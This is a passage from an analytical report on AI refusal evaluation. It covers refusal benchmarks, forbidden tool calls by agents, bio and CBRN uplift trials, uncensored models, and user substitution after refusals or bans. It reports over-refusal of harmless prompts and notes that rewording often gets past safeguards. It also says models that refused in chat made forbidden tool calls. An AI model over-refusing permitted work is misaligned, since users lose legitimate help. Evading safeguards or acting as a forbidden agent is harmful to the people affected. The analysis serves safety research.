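Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and gave partial answers with caveats to at least a tenth of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave such answers 64% of the time. DeepSeek R1 never refused a dual-use prompt outright but held something back in 36% of its replies.

When a score has only two outcomes, counting partial replies as refusals hides the help they gave. Counting every non-refusal as a success for the attacker can exaggerate the danger, because some partial replies contain little that anyone could use. The labels in *RefusalBench* show that a model left something out, but not how much the rest would help someone in a laboratory.

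Models with the same refusal rate can also differ in how consistently they refuse. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built about 10,000 prompts, intended to be harmless, in clusters of close paraphrases. They compared each refused prompt with the most similar prompts that the same model had accepted. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused 4.7% of the prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals passed the threshold for a serious conflict with similar prompts it had accepted, against 0.4% of Qwen's. Some of these conflicts may reflect real differences between prompts, because the automatic filter that checked whether the paraphrases kept their meaning was fairly permissive. Still, users of an erratic model may learn that rewording a harmless question often gets it answered.

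### From chat to tools

The tests described so far only had models write text. Many models now work as agents, which can call software tools to send a message, look up a record or move money. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether a model that refuses a request in chat also refuses to carry it out with tools.

The test set has 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request has a chat version and versions in which the model also has tools, such as one that changes a student's grade. Twenty fixed rules, rather than a judge model, flag forbidden tool calls, such as those that ask for protected health data or leave a required approval blank. The rules rarely raised false alarms, flagging between 1.4% and 3.4% of runs on harmless requests.

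Qwen3-14B refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat and Llama-3.1-70B refused 76%, so the two models would seem about equally safe in a chat test. When Gupta and colleagues gave them tools, Qwen made a forbidden tool call on 52% of the requests it had refused in chat, and Llama did so on 23%. Across the five models tested, this rate ranged from 10% to 52%.

The low rate of forbidden calls for Command R 7B, the model at 10%, is only partly reassuring, because it seems to come largely from the model not using tools much. The model called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was forbidden. It also called a tool on only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

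The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because the tool prompts explicitly mentioned them, so the wording changed along with what the model could do. All five models are ones that anyone can download, and the most advanced commercial agents may behave differently. Standing instructions also mattered. Under neutral instructions, Gemma 3 27B made forbidden calls on 25% of the requests it had refused in chat, and Qwen did so on 63%. With a safety reminder, the rate fell to 3% for Gemma but only to 39% for Qwen. Despite these limits, the results show that a developer can't assume a chat score applies to an agent. As more people use agents, chat refusal rates will describe a smaller share of what models do.

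### Why the scores are not estimates of harm

A refusal test set is not enough to estimate harm, because it doesn't measure how often people make each kind of request, how severe each failure is, or what happens as a result.

Test designers choose prompts to find a model's limits, so the prompts aren't a sample of what users ask. A third of the *RefusalBench* prompts involve toxins or tightly controlled organisms, surely a larger share than in an ordinary biologist's work. The choice of prompts can greatly change a score. The model Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 0.6% of those in BOLD, a test set drawn from Wikipedia. Neither figure is the model's "true" over-refusal rate, which depends on who is using it and for what. Adding more prompts of the same kind would make each figure more precise but no closer to the rate that users experience.

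Refusal rates can also depend on a model's standing instructions. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative sets of instructions on 36 of their prompts. For the three non-Anthropic models in this check, the refusal rate varied by 27 to 87 percentage points, depending on the model. A business that builds a product on one of these models writes its own instructions, so the published score may not apply to its customers.

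The mix of requests models receive can even reverse their ranking. In an invented example, two models each receive 1,000 harmful requests about weapons and 10,000 about fraud in a month.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons prompts refused in the test | 95% | 80% |
| Fraud prompts refused in the test | 80% | 90% |
| Average test score | 87.5% | 85% |
| Weapons requests answered in a month | 50 | 200 |
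| Fraud requests answered in a month | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| All harmful requests answered | 2,050 | 1,200 |

Model A has the better test score but answers 70% more harmful requests, because it is weak on the kind that people send most. Differences in severity can reverse the order again, even though the test results stay the same. Model B answers 150 more weapons requests and 1,000 fewer fraud requests, so if an answer about weapons does more than about seven times as much harm as one about fraud, Model A is safer.

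Weighting real scores by traffic can also change the ranking of models. Yu and colleagues write that it preserves the ranking, which is true within one category, because every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but not always true of the total. In their data, which cover models from 2024, Claude 3 Opus refused an average of 85% of prompts across self-harm, hate, sexual content and violence, and Llama 3 8B refused 83%. If we weight the failures by WildChat's traffic shares and add up the four categories, Opus would have about 20 failures per 1,000 queries and Llama about 14, because sexual content makes up most of this traffic and Opus refused less of it. Many people would consider an explicit story much less serious than help with an attack, but neither the refusal rates nor the traffic figures account for severity.

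A test set also gives no weight to a harm that nobody thought to write prompts for. Yu and colleagues classed 170 of their 210 test sets as covering only known, well-understood risks, and 2 as designed to find entirely unforeseen ones.

Finally, refusal tests don't measure outcomes. The evaluator reads a harmful reply, but no user acts on it, and in the tool experiment the researchers scored the calls without carrying them out. Uplift trials try to answer the separate question of whether the reply would have given someone anything they couldn't find elsewhere. Refusal tests also don't follow people after a refusal.

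### The case for test sets

Despite these limits, test sets are the best tool available for some purposes. They take few resources to run: the main part of *RefusalBench* needs only 705 replies from each model and no human participants. Developers can also use them before release, when they can still change the model before anyone is hurt. A cohort study can only begin once people are using the system, and by the time it ends the developer may have replaced the model several times.

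Because the prompts stay fixed, evaluators can trace a change in refusals to a particular version. Weidener and colleagues could identify which prompts Claude Opus 4.7 refused and its predecessor answered. If depression rose among chatbot users over the same period, researchers would have to separate the new version's effect from changes in who was using it, what else they were using and what else was happening in their lives. A test score describes one product on one date, but it doesn't always reflect the model alone. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals in *RefusalBench* carried the same reason label, which suggests that they used a few standard messages, and some may have come from a filter around the model.

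When test prompts are fixed and public, developers can tune a model to them, or the prompts can end up in the training data. Either can raise the score without changing how the model treats real users. Designers can reduce this problem by keeping some prompts private, as Weidener and colleagues did with their 15 most dangerous ones.

Test sets can also find problems that affect groups too small to stand out in overall figures. Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who said only that they were proud to be Jewish. Airavata wrote harmful content for 9% of toxic prompts about mental disability, more than twice its overall rate on that test set. A developer can act on such results without knowing how many users the problems affect.

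The case for refusal test sets is strongest for requests so dangerous that a single answer matters, such as those for help in starting an epidemic. The 15 prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse are of this kind. Seven models refused all 75 attempts (each prompt five times), while Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one. Even without usage data, these results show that those three lack a safeguard that the other seven have.

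A perfect score of 75 refusals in 75 attempts is compatible with a true refusal rate as low as 95% by the method Weidener and colleagues use, which would mean about 50 answers per 1,000 attempts. That limit is optimistic because the 75 attempts were five tries at each of 15 prompts, and repeating a prompt provides less information than trying a new one. If only the 15 separate prompts count, the lower limit falls to 80%. To show by the same method that a model answers fewer than 1 in 1,000 such requests, a developer would need it to refuse every one of about 3,800 different prompts.

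## Experiments on what a model adds beyond other tools

Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could do with the other tools available. To measure it, researchers give people a task, randomly choose who may use the model so that the groups are similar at the start, and compare the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers use the word for ordinary gains in performance as well as for gains in the ability to cause harm.

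### The design of an uplift trial

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The uplift ratio compares the two conditions that involve people:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

If 10% of people complete a task with a search engine and 25% complete it with a model, U is 2.5. A U of 1 means the model added nothing, and a U below 1 means people did worse with it.

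The AI-alone condition helps explain the gain. If the model completes the same task 40% of the time by itself, people who reach only 25% with it are using it badly. With practice they might do much better, so U could rise without any change to the model.

When nobody succeeds without AI, the denominator is zero, so U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that warrants the highest scrutiny. But a small trial can produce this result by luck. If 5% of people could do the task unaided, a control group of ten has a 60% chance of including none of them. U is also infinite whether the model raises the success rate from zero to 1 in 1,000 or to 1 in 2, so readers need the underlying rates as well as the ratio, as they do with relative risk.

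Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use safe proxy tasks that need similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tasks on features such as complexity and required expertise, then checking that results on a proxy predict results on similar tasks. They suggest that a proxy should explain at least a quarter of the variation in those results. That leaves up to three quarters unexplained, and researchers can't test a proxy against a real attack.

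Sample size is the other big problem. A missed danger is worse than a false alarm here, so Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to pick the smallest effect that would worry them, such as a U of 5, and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If 5% of people succeed unaided, the usual formula gives about 77 people per group to detect a fivefold effect and about 715 to detect a doubling. A trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small, so to claim safety, researchers should show that the effect lies below a limit they set in advance.

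### Results in the laboratory and on screen

The largest trial in a physical laboratory took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model the construction of a virus, using a safe stand-in. All of them could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety filters off.

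Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates, U, is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true values compatible with the data) from 0.24 to 2.62. The models seemed to help with parts of the work. Among people with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, and the model group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing how few people finished, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

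These results make a fivefold uplift very unlikely for novices using those models but are compatible with a doubling. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. The internet group's rate was much lower than planned, which left only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

On-screen tasks gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models of the same generation raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's main figure of 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). U, the ratio of the accuracies, is about 3.5.

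Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. Models gave no advantage on only one test set, a virus design problem for which the researchers had given every participant the key published paper. People without models scored 58% and people with them 53%. Some refusals and a missing part of the instructions make that comparison less reliable, but it fits the idea that uplift shrinks when the control group has a good source.

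One explanation for the gap between on-screen and laboratory results is that chatbots can't teach manual skill. Both groups in Active Site's study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But bad advice from the models also contributed. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reviewed the notebooks and chat transcripts for a DNA assembly task. The original analysis implied that 56 people in the model group had chosen the right materials and 12 of them (21%) had succeeded. Only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on work could be as high as 41%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

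### Expert-level plans without uplift

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the biggest uplift trial so far, with 527 non-expert participants. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The trial tested an unnamed Amazon model before its release. One group wrote attack plans with only web search, another wrote them with the model, and a third wrote them without the model and revised them with it the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

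The researchers set a threshold in advance for each of the four kinds of weapon. It required a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the grading scale, both for people who started with the model and for people who used it to revise. Only the radiological plans met it. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and the model no longer crossed the threshold in a follow-up test. The paper reports these pass-or-fail decisions rather than an uplift ratio with an interval.

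Experts rated between 19% (biological) and 69% (chemical) of the model-assisted plans as expert-level across the four areas. A judge who read only the model's output would probably have considered it dangerous in all four, but the trial found material uplift in only one. This is the clearest evidence that a high-quality answer doesn't always make a material difference.

The threshold was hard to cross, though. The researchers used the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real risks. The chemical plans improved on some practical measures when people revised them with the model, but this didn't count as crossing the threshold because the other comparison showed no such gain. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts were estimating whether they would work.

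### Newer models

Small trials by developers suggest that uplift has been growing. Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and Claude. Each group had only about eight to ten people. Vaccaro and colleagues list a U of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.7 for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. In a later trial on virology protocols, people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's safety documentation.

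Much stronger models have replaced the models tested in the Active Site and on-screen trials. Anthropic's latest, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, were released in November 2026. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot on a harmless programming task, gives some idea of how much a newer model can matter. People randomly assigned to Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight.

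It is hard for trials to keep up with this pace. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, writes in an essay for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year. He suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers run on every model. Vaccaro and colleagues go further and propose predicting uplift from a model's benchmark scores. That looks optimistic for now, because few trials are available to fit such a formula to, and they used very different tasks.

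### From one person's uplift to expected harm

An uplift ratio describes people who are already attempting a task. To estimate harm in a population, we also need the number of people who would try, their chance of success and the severity of each success. Suppose that $N$ people would try with or without the model, that each has a chance $q$ of succeeding with ordinary tools, and that each success does an amount of harm $S$. The model raises the chance to $Uq$, so the extra expected harm is

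$$\Delta H = N \times q\,(U - 1) \times S$$

In this invented example, three very different situations add the same expected cost:

| | People who try | Chance without model | Chance with model | U | Extra successes | Cost of each | Extra expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small uplift, many people | 100,000 | 10% | 11% | 1.1 | 1,000 | $1,000 | $1 million |
| Large uplift, few people | 2,500 | 10% | 50% | 5 | 1,000 | $1,000 | $1 million |
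| Large uplift, rare disaster | 10 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 5 | 0.004 | $250 million | $1 million |

A trial would need about 28 people per group to have a 95% chance of detecting the change from 10% to 50%, but about 24,000 per group to detect the change from 10% to 11%. Every trial described here would probably miss the smaller change, even though it does just as much damage in total, which is another example of Rose's paradox. Trials also can't measure the rare disaster at its real success rate, so researchers have to use easier proxy tasks and hope that the ratio is the same for the real one.

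The trials don't measure $N$ either, because researchers recruit the participants and tell them what to attempt. Access to a model might lead people to try who otherwise never would have, in which case the formula's estimate would be too low. For a rough idea of the success rate, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues cite a database in which 11 of 387 chemical plots and none of 89 biological plots caused 100 or more casualties. Zero in 89 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, so the baseline is uncertain even without a model.

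Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts what uplift would mean for the risk of a major outbreak. Their median forecast was a 0.3% chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Most had expected the models to help much more than they did at Active Site, and the median fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after learning the results. For a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without, the median was 0.7%.

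A fivefold uplift in the laboratory became roughly a doubling of estimated risk. That seems reasonable, because trained scientists and laboratory accidents can also cause outbreaks. If a third of the risk came from attempts that the models made five times as likely to succeed, the total would slightly more than double. These estimates are opinions rather than measurements, but even this modest increase is serious. At 100,000 deaths per outbreak, an extra 0.4 percentage points of annual risk means 400 more expected deaths a year.

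### Whether low uplift makes refusals unnecessary

If people do just as well without a model, a refusal inconveniences everyone with a legitimate question without hindering attackers. The Active Site result supports this view for novices in mid-2025, because models with their filters off made no clear difference to the final outcome. Refusals may not have been stopping much anyway, since about 90% of the people with models in the on-screen trial gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards.

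Researchers with ordinary questions can also turn to other models. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), written by a biologist, describes a question about a method for preparing clinical samples, which Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. A colleague with expertise in the subject scored answers from two freely downloadable models at 85%, and the older Claude Opus 5 at 75%. One question and one grader can't establish much in general, but in this case the refusal withheld very little that other models didn't provide.

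Critics reply that the evidence covers the wrong people and old models. Righetti points out that the Active Site trial tested only whether novices could do laboratory work, and that trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run. Experts start with a higher chance of success, so even a small proportional increase could add more risk. He also argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to develop. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons.

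Severity also changes how to read an uncertain result. A developer can reasonably go by the best estimate of U for a minor fraud and accept being wrong sometimes, but the upper limit of the interval matters more for an epidemic. Active Site's best estimate suggests no added danger, while at the upper limit novices would succeed 2.6 times as often.

That is a good reason to refuse a narrow set of requests, but not to refuse biology in general. Anthropic has moved toward narrower refusals. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company kept strong biology safeguards on Fable, the version open to everyone, and let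 biomedical organizations apply for access to Mythos, which is the same underlying model.

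## Where refused and excluded users go

The biologist whom Claude Opus 5.5 refused got answers from freely downloadable models instead. This is called substitution, in which a refused or excluded user moves to another tool or source that may be more or less safe. Whether a refusal lowers total harm depends on how many people move and what they find.

### The break-even condition

Suppose that answering a certain kind of request causes an expected harm $a$ per user. If the model refuses, a share $s$ of users get an answer elsewhere, which causes an expected harm $b$ for each of them, and the others give up. Both harms are relative to getting no answer from anyone. Refusing lowers total harm only when

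$$s \times b < a$$

Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests, and its answers would lead to harm 1% of the time ($a$), while answers from another source would do so 4% of the time ($b$). Answering every request would lead to 10 harms. Refusing them all would lead to 8 harms if 20% of users switched to the other source, and 12 if 30% did. Refusing and answering lead to equal harm when the share of users who switch is $a/b$, or 25%.

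If the other source is safer than the model, as a helpline might be for someone in crisis, refusing lowers harm even when everyone switches. If the other source is as dangerous as the model, refusing prevents harm only among the people who give up. Uplift trials help compare the two sources, because a model that adds nothing over a search engine has an $a$ about equal to the search engine's $b$. The trials can't estimate $s$, because the researchers decide which tools each participant may use.

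Users who switch may also differ from those who give up. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 users are determined and have a 5.5% risk if the model answers, while the other 900 are curious and have a 0.5% risk. The average risk is still 1%, and we still assume that the other source makes everyone's risk four times higher. If all the determined users and 100 of the curious ones switch, the share who switch is 20%, as before, but refusing now leads to 24 harms instead of 8. So $b$ should be the risk among users who switch, which could be much higher than the risk for an average user.

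The simple condition leaves out two costs of refusing. Some refused requests were legitimate, and those users may come to harm because they had no answer. Other users get annoyed and leave for good, so that all their later conversations happen somewhere else. With both costs included, refusing lowers total harm when

$$s\,b + w\,k + \ell\,d < a$$

Here $w$ is the share of refused requests that were legitimate and $k$ is the average harm to those users from the refusal. The share of users who leave for good is $\ell$, and $d$ is the extra harm from each leaver's later conversations. An invented example shows how much these terms can matter:

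| Invented example, per 1,000 requests | Expected harms |
|---|---|
| The model answers everything | 10 |
| The model refuses and 20% of users switch | 8 |
| Half the requests were legitimate, and 1 in 200 of those users comes to harm without an answer | 2.5 more |
| 2% of users leave for good and have 100 later conversations each, at a risk 0.2 percentage points higher | 4 more |
| Refusing, with both extra costs | 14.5 |

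Only 20 people leave in this example, but they add half as much harm as all the refused users who look elsewhere for that one answer. The term can also be negative, because someone who leaves a chatbot that was making them more isolated, and doesn't replace it, is better off. A developer can estimate $w$ by having people review refused prompts. Estimating $d$ is much harder, because the developer can see that an account is inactive but not what the person is using now.

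### The supply of alternatives

*RefusalBench* showed that leading models differ widely in what they refuse. A user refused by one can therefore often get an answer from another. Users can also turn to uncensored models, which are copies of openly downloadable models that someone has altered to rarely refuse.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) surveys this supply from January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, along with 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on an ordinary computer. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, they found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. They classed 411 of these (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning built for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could be used for good or bad purposes, and the largest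 category was general-purpose chatbots, at 37%. An AI model sorted the Hugging Face entries, so the totals may not be exact.

This supply would be hard to remove. On average, other people repackage each original 2.4 times, often under separate accounts and on separate sites, so taking down the original leaves the copies in place. A developer probably can't count on takedowns to reduce the share of its refused users who find an answer.

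None of these figures is a count of users, though. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars (roughly equivalent to bookmarks) between them, or about seven each. Most of these projects look small, even though stars can miss a lot of use. The messaging service Telegram, which 110 of the applications mention, lets people with no technical skill talk to a bot without ever visiting GitHub.

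The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Releases of original uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to about 338, but only from November 2025, after the number of new applications had already increased. 10a Labs found that growth in applications coincided with models becoming easier to install. If users behave like the people who build applications, convenience affects switching more than the number of available models does.

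These models also tend to be small. About 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small enough to run on a good laptop. Models this small are usually much less capable than the leading commercial ones, and how this affects $b$ depends on the kind of request. A less capable source is safer when the danger is that the user will succeed, as with a weapon, but worse when the danger is that the user will get wrong information, as with the dose of a drug. So the same small model could justify refusing the weapon request and answering the drug question.

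### Whether users switch

Many people already use more than one chatbot, so they can switch to another within seconds of a refusal. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of seven chatbots in late 2025. Of the 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used at least two in the past six months and 52.9% had used three or more.

Refusals also seem to influence which chatbot people choose. When Awan and colleagues asked users for the most frustrating limitation, 15.3% of the 170 answers were about censorship, including refusals of legitimate requests. Only invented facts came up more often, at 22.4%. Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, rated its content policy as their most important reason for using it, although the sample included only 26 of them.

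The survey had no question about what people do after a refusal, but it did have one about what paying users would do if the price rose by 25%. Of 69 people who paid for ChatGPT, 30 would keep their plan, 15 would move to a cheaper one, 14 would switch to a competitor and 10 would stop using AI tools. Of the 24 who would leave, then, 58% would go to a rival, well above the 25% in the worked example. This is only a loose analogy, because a price rise affects every conversation while a refusal affects one, and people often don't do what they say they would in a survey. The participants also came mostly from technology forums on Reddit and from professional networks, and 79.5% of them used AI daily or almost daily, so ordinary users probably know fewer alternatives than they do.

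In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analyzed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user types a prompt, sees answers from two models and votes for the better one. Pasch used a classifier to sort the answers by type. Normal answers won 36% of the time (ties keep this below half). Refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to live data, won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against normal answers.

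Users minded ethical refusals less when the request was highly sensitive, such as one about something illegal. They also preferred refusals that were detailed and addressed what they had asked. A developer might therefore lose fewer users by refusing only clearly dangerous requests and explaining why. But these votes measure preference between two answers already on the screen. Choosing the other model's answer took no effort, whereas someone using a single chatbot would have to look for one.

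Some refused users stay with the same model and reword the request. This probably often works, since few participants in the on-screen biology trial seemed to have trouble with safeguards. In the break-even condition, retrying counts as switching to a source where $b$ equals $a$, so the refusal only causes a short delay.

A convenient new source doesn't always draw people away from an old one. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares Reddit communities whose questions a chatbot can answer directly with control communities. After ChatGPT's launch, posts in the first group rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the controls, and the 95% confidence interval rules out a fall of more than 3.4%. Earlier research found a 25% fall at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. This is another analogy, since nobody had refused these people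 anything, but it shows that switching can vary greatly between groups. An estimate of $s$ for programmers may therefore be useless for people asking about their health.

### Character.AI's ban for teenagers

A company that excludes a whole group of users creates a natural experiment, in which researchers can compare what happens before and after a change they didn't control. Character.AI, where people talk to characters created by other users, had many teenage users when it did this in November 2025. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company announced the ban on October 29, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children. From November 25, users under 18 could no longer have open-ended conversations with the characters, according to the Australian online safety regulator eSafety.

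Sherwood News reports that Character.AI phased in the ban for some of its heaviest young users, who could still chat for an hour during a grace period of several weeks. Teenagers could also stay for other features. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* describes a new format called Stories, in which they pick characters and make choices as a structured plot unfolds. Some teenagers may therefore have replaced open chat with another Character.AI product.

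Traffic figures don't show users leaving in large numbers. The analytics company Similarweb estimated 185.5 million visits to the website in October, 181.2 million in November, 191.2 million in December and 194.4 million in January, according to DemandSage. November's total is lower than October's because the month is a day shorter; visits per day rose slightly. If under-18s had made 10% of the October visits and all of them had left, adult visits would have had to grow by 16% to reach January's total. This is possible, but it seems at least as likely that many teenagers stayed or that they had made up a small share of visits. Similarweb's demographic figures leave out under-18s, so they can't show which of these happened.

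Teenagers could also stay by lying about their age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, criticizes the company's weak enforcement and notes that it is easy to sign up with a false age. Age limits on other chatbots don't seem to work well either. The most popular ones require users to be at least 13, but 36% of American 9-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). A teenager who stays with a false age may be worse off than before, because the service now treats them as an adult.

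Surveys from before and after the ban don't show where the excluded teenagers went, because their questions differed. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,458 American teenagers and found that 64% used chatbots. According to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, 9% had used Character.AI and 59% had used ChatGPT. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, four months after the ban. Of those who used AI, 40% named ChatGPT as their main tool, more than any other, and no companion app made the list. But the children were asked for only one tool, so a teenager who did homework with ChatGPT and talked to a companion at night would probably have named ChatGPT, before or after the ban.

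Character.AI had rival companion apps, including PolyBuzz, which advertised itself as unrestricted. The parental-control company Qustodio found that 1.9% of the Australian children in its 2025 data used PolyBuzz and 1.3% used Character.AI, as reported in Scoop's *Australian Children Spent More Than Two Hours A Day On TikTok*. In *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about young people and AI companions, 62% of the teenagers' posts that named any platform mentioned Character.AI, and 2.6% mentioned Janitor AI, another rival. These figures show which apps young people knew about, but not whether anyone moved from one to another.

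None of this evidence isolates the effect of the ban, so we can't use it to estimate $s$. A fairly small study could have produced an estimate. Nine percent of Pew's sample is about 130 teenagers. If researchers had asked the same teenagers a few months later what they were using instead, and 30% had named another companion app, the margin of error would have been about 8 percentage points. The researchers would also have needed a comparison group, such as 18- and 19-year-olds who kept their access, because teenagers stop using apps for many reasons.

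It is now too late to collect good data on the first months after the ban, and later comparisons would be difficult. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes users revolting over advertisements, usage limits and other changes, so people had many other reasons to leave. The company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* in October 2026 that it had filed for bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer. In December it said that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that under-18s' accounts would not transfer.

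### What excluded users lose

People who give up after a refusal or a ban count as harmless in the simple condition, but some of them lose something they valued. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) examines Reddit posts about teenagers who rely heavily on companion chatbots. Some users had used the chatbots to help them cope with difficult periods, and felt that age restrictions took that help away. Several supported protections such as blocking sexual content but objected to a sudden, total ban. They wanted time to adjust and an alternative. People who barely noticed the ban had little reason to write about it, so the posts can't show how common these reactions were.

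In a larger example, a Chinese rule that took effect in July 2026 forced ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to withdraw their companion apps (Stanciuc, *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*, 2026). ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes a woman who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. Such grief is a harm, but it may also be a sign of the dependence that regulators worry about, in which case a short period of distress could be justified.

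The share of users who find a replacement, $s$, may well be lower under the Chinese rule than under Character.AI's ban. A teenager who lost Character.AI could quickly download a rival, but users have fewer easy alternatives when three of a country's largest technology companies withdraw their apps at once. Those who do find a replacement may end up with smaller and less careful providers, so $b$ could rise while $s$ falls.

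### Harm reduction and the replies to it

Harm reduction is a public health approach that tries to make risky behaviour less dangerous without requiring people to stop. Needle exchanges, for example, give clean syringes to people who inject drugs. Applied to chatbots, the argument is that someone who asks how much of a drug is dangerous, or whether it is safe to combine with an antidepressant, may already have the drug. If the chatbot refuses to answer, they still have the drug but rely on a guess, a friend or a less accurate chatbot.

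$a$ can be negative for someone who has already decided to take the drug, because an accurate answer leaves them safer than no answer. But the same answer may persuade someone who hasn't decided that the drug is safe enough to try. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a dose, and accurate information cuts the risk of serious harm from 2% to 1%. If 900 had already decided to take the drug and the answer persuades another 30, answering leads to 9.3 harms and refusing leads to 18. If only 200 had decided and the answer persuades another 400, answering leads to 6 harms and refusing leads to 4. With these risks, answering does less harm as long as it persuades fewer people than had already decided.

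The example assumes that refused users find no good information elsewhere. If half of the 900 find a reliable website, refusing leads to 13.5 harms instead of 18, so answering is still better, but by a smaller margin. A model could also do better than either option by giving the safety information and pointing out reasons not to take the drug. A test set that scores any answer about drug doses as a failure would penalize that response.

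Critics make three replies. One is that even small obstacles deter casual users, especially those acting on a whim. The price question in Awan and colleagues' survey gives this some support, since 10 of the 69 ChatGPT subscribers said they would stop using AI altogether. So does the finding that uncensored applications spread as installation became easier. But friction works least well on determined users, who caused more than half of the harm in the earlier example despite being only a tenth of the total. The reply is also a poor argument for refusing someone who has already bought the drug.

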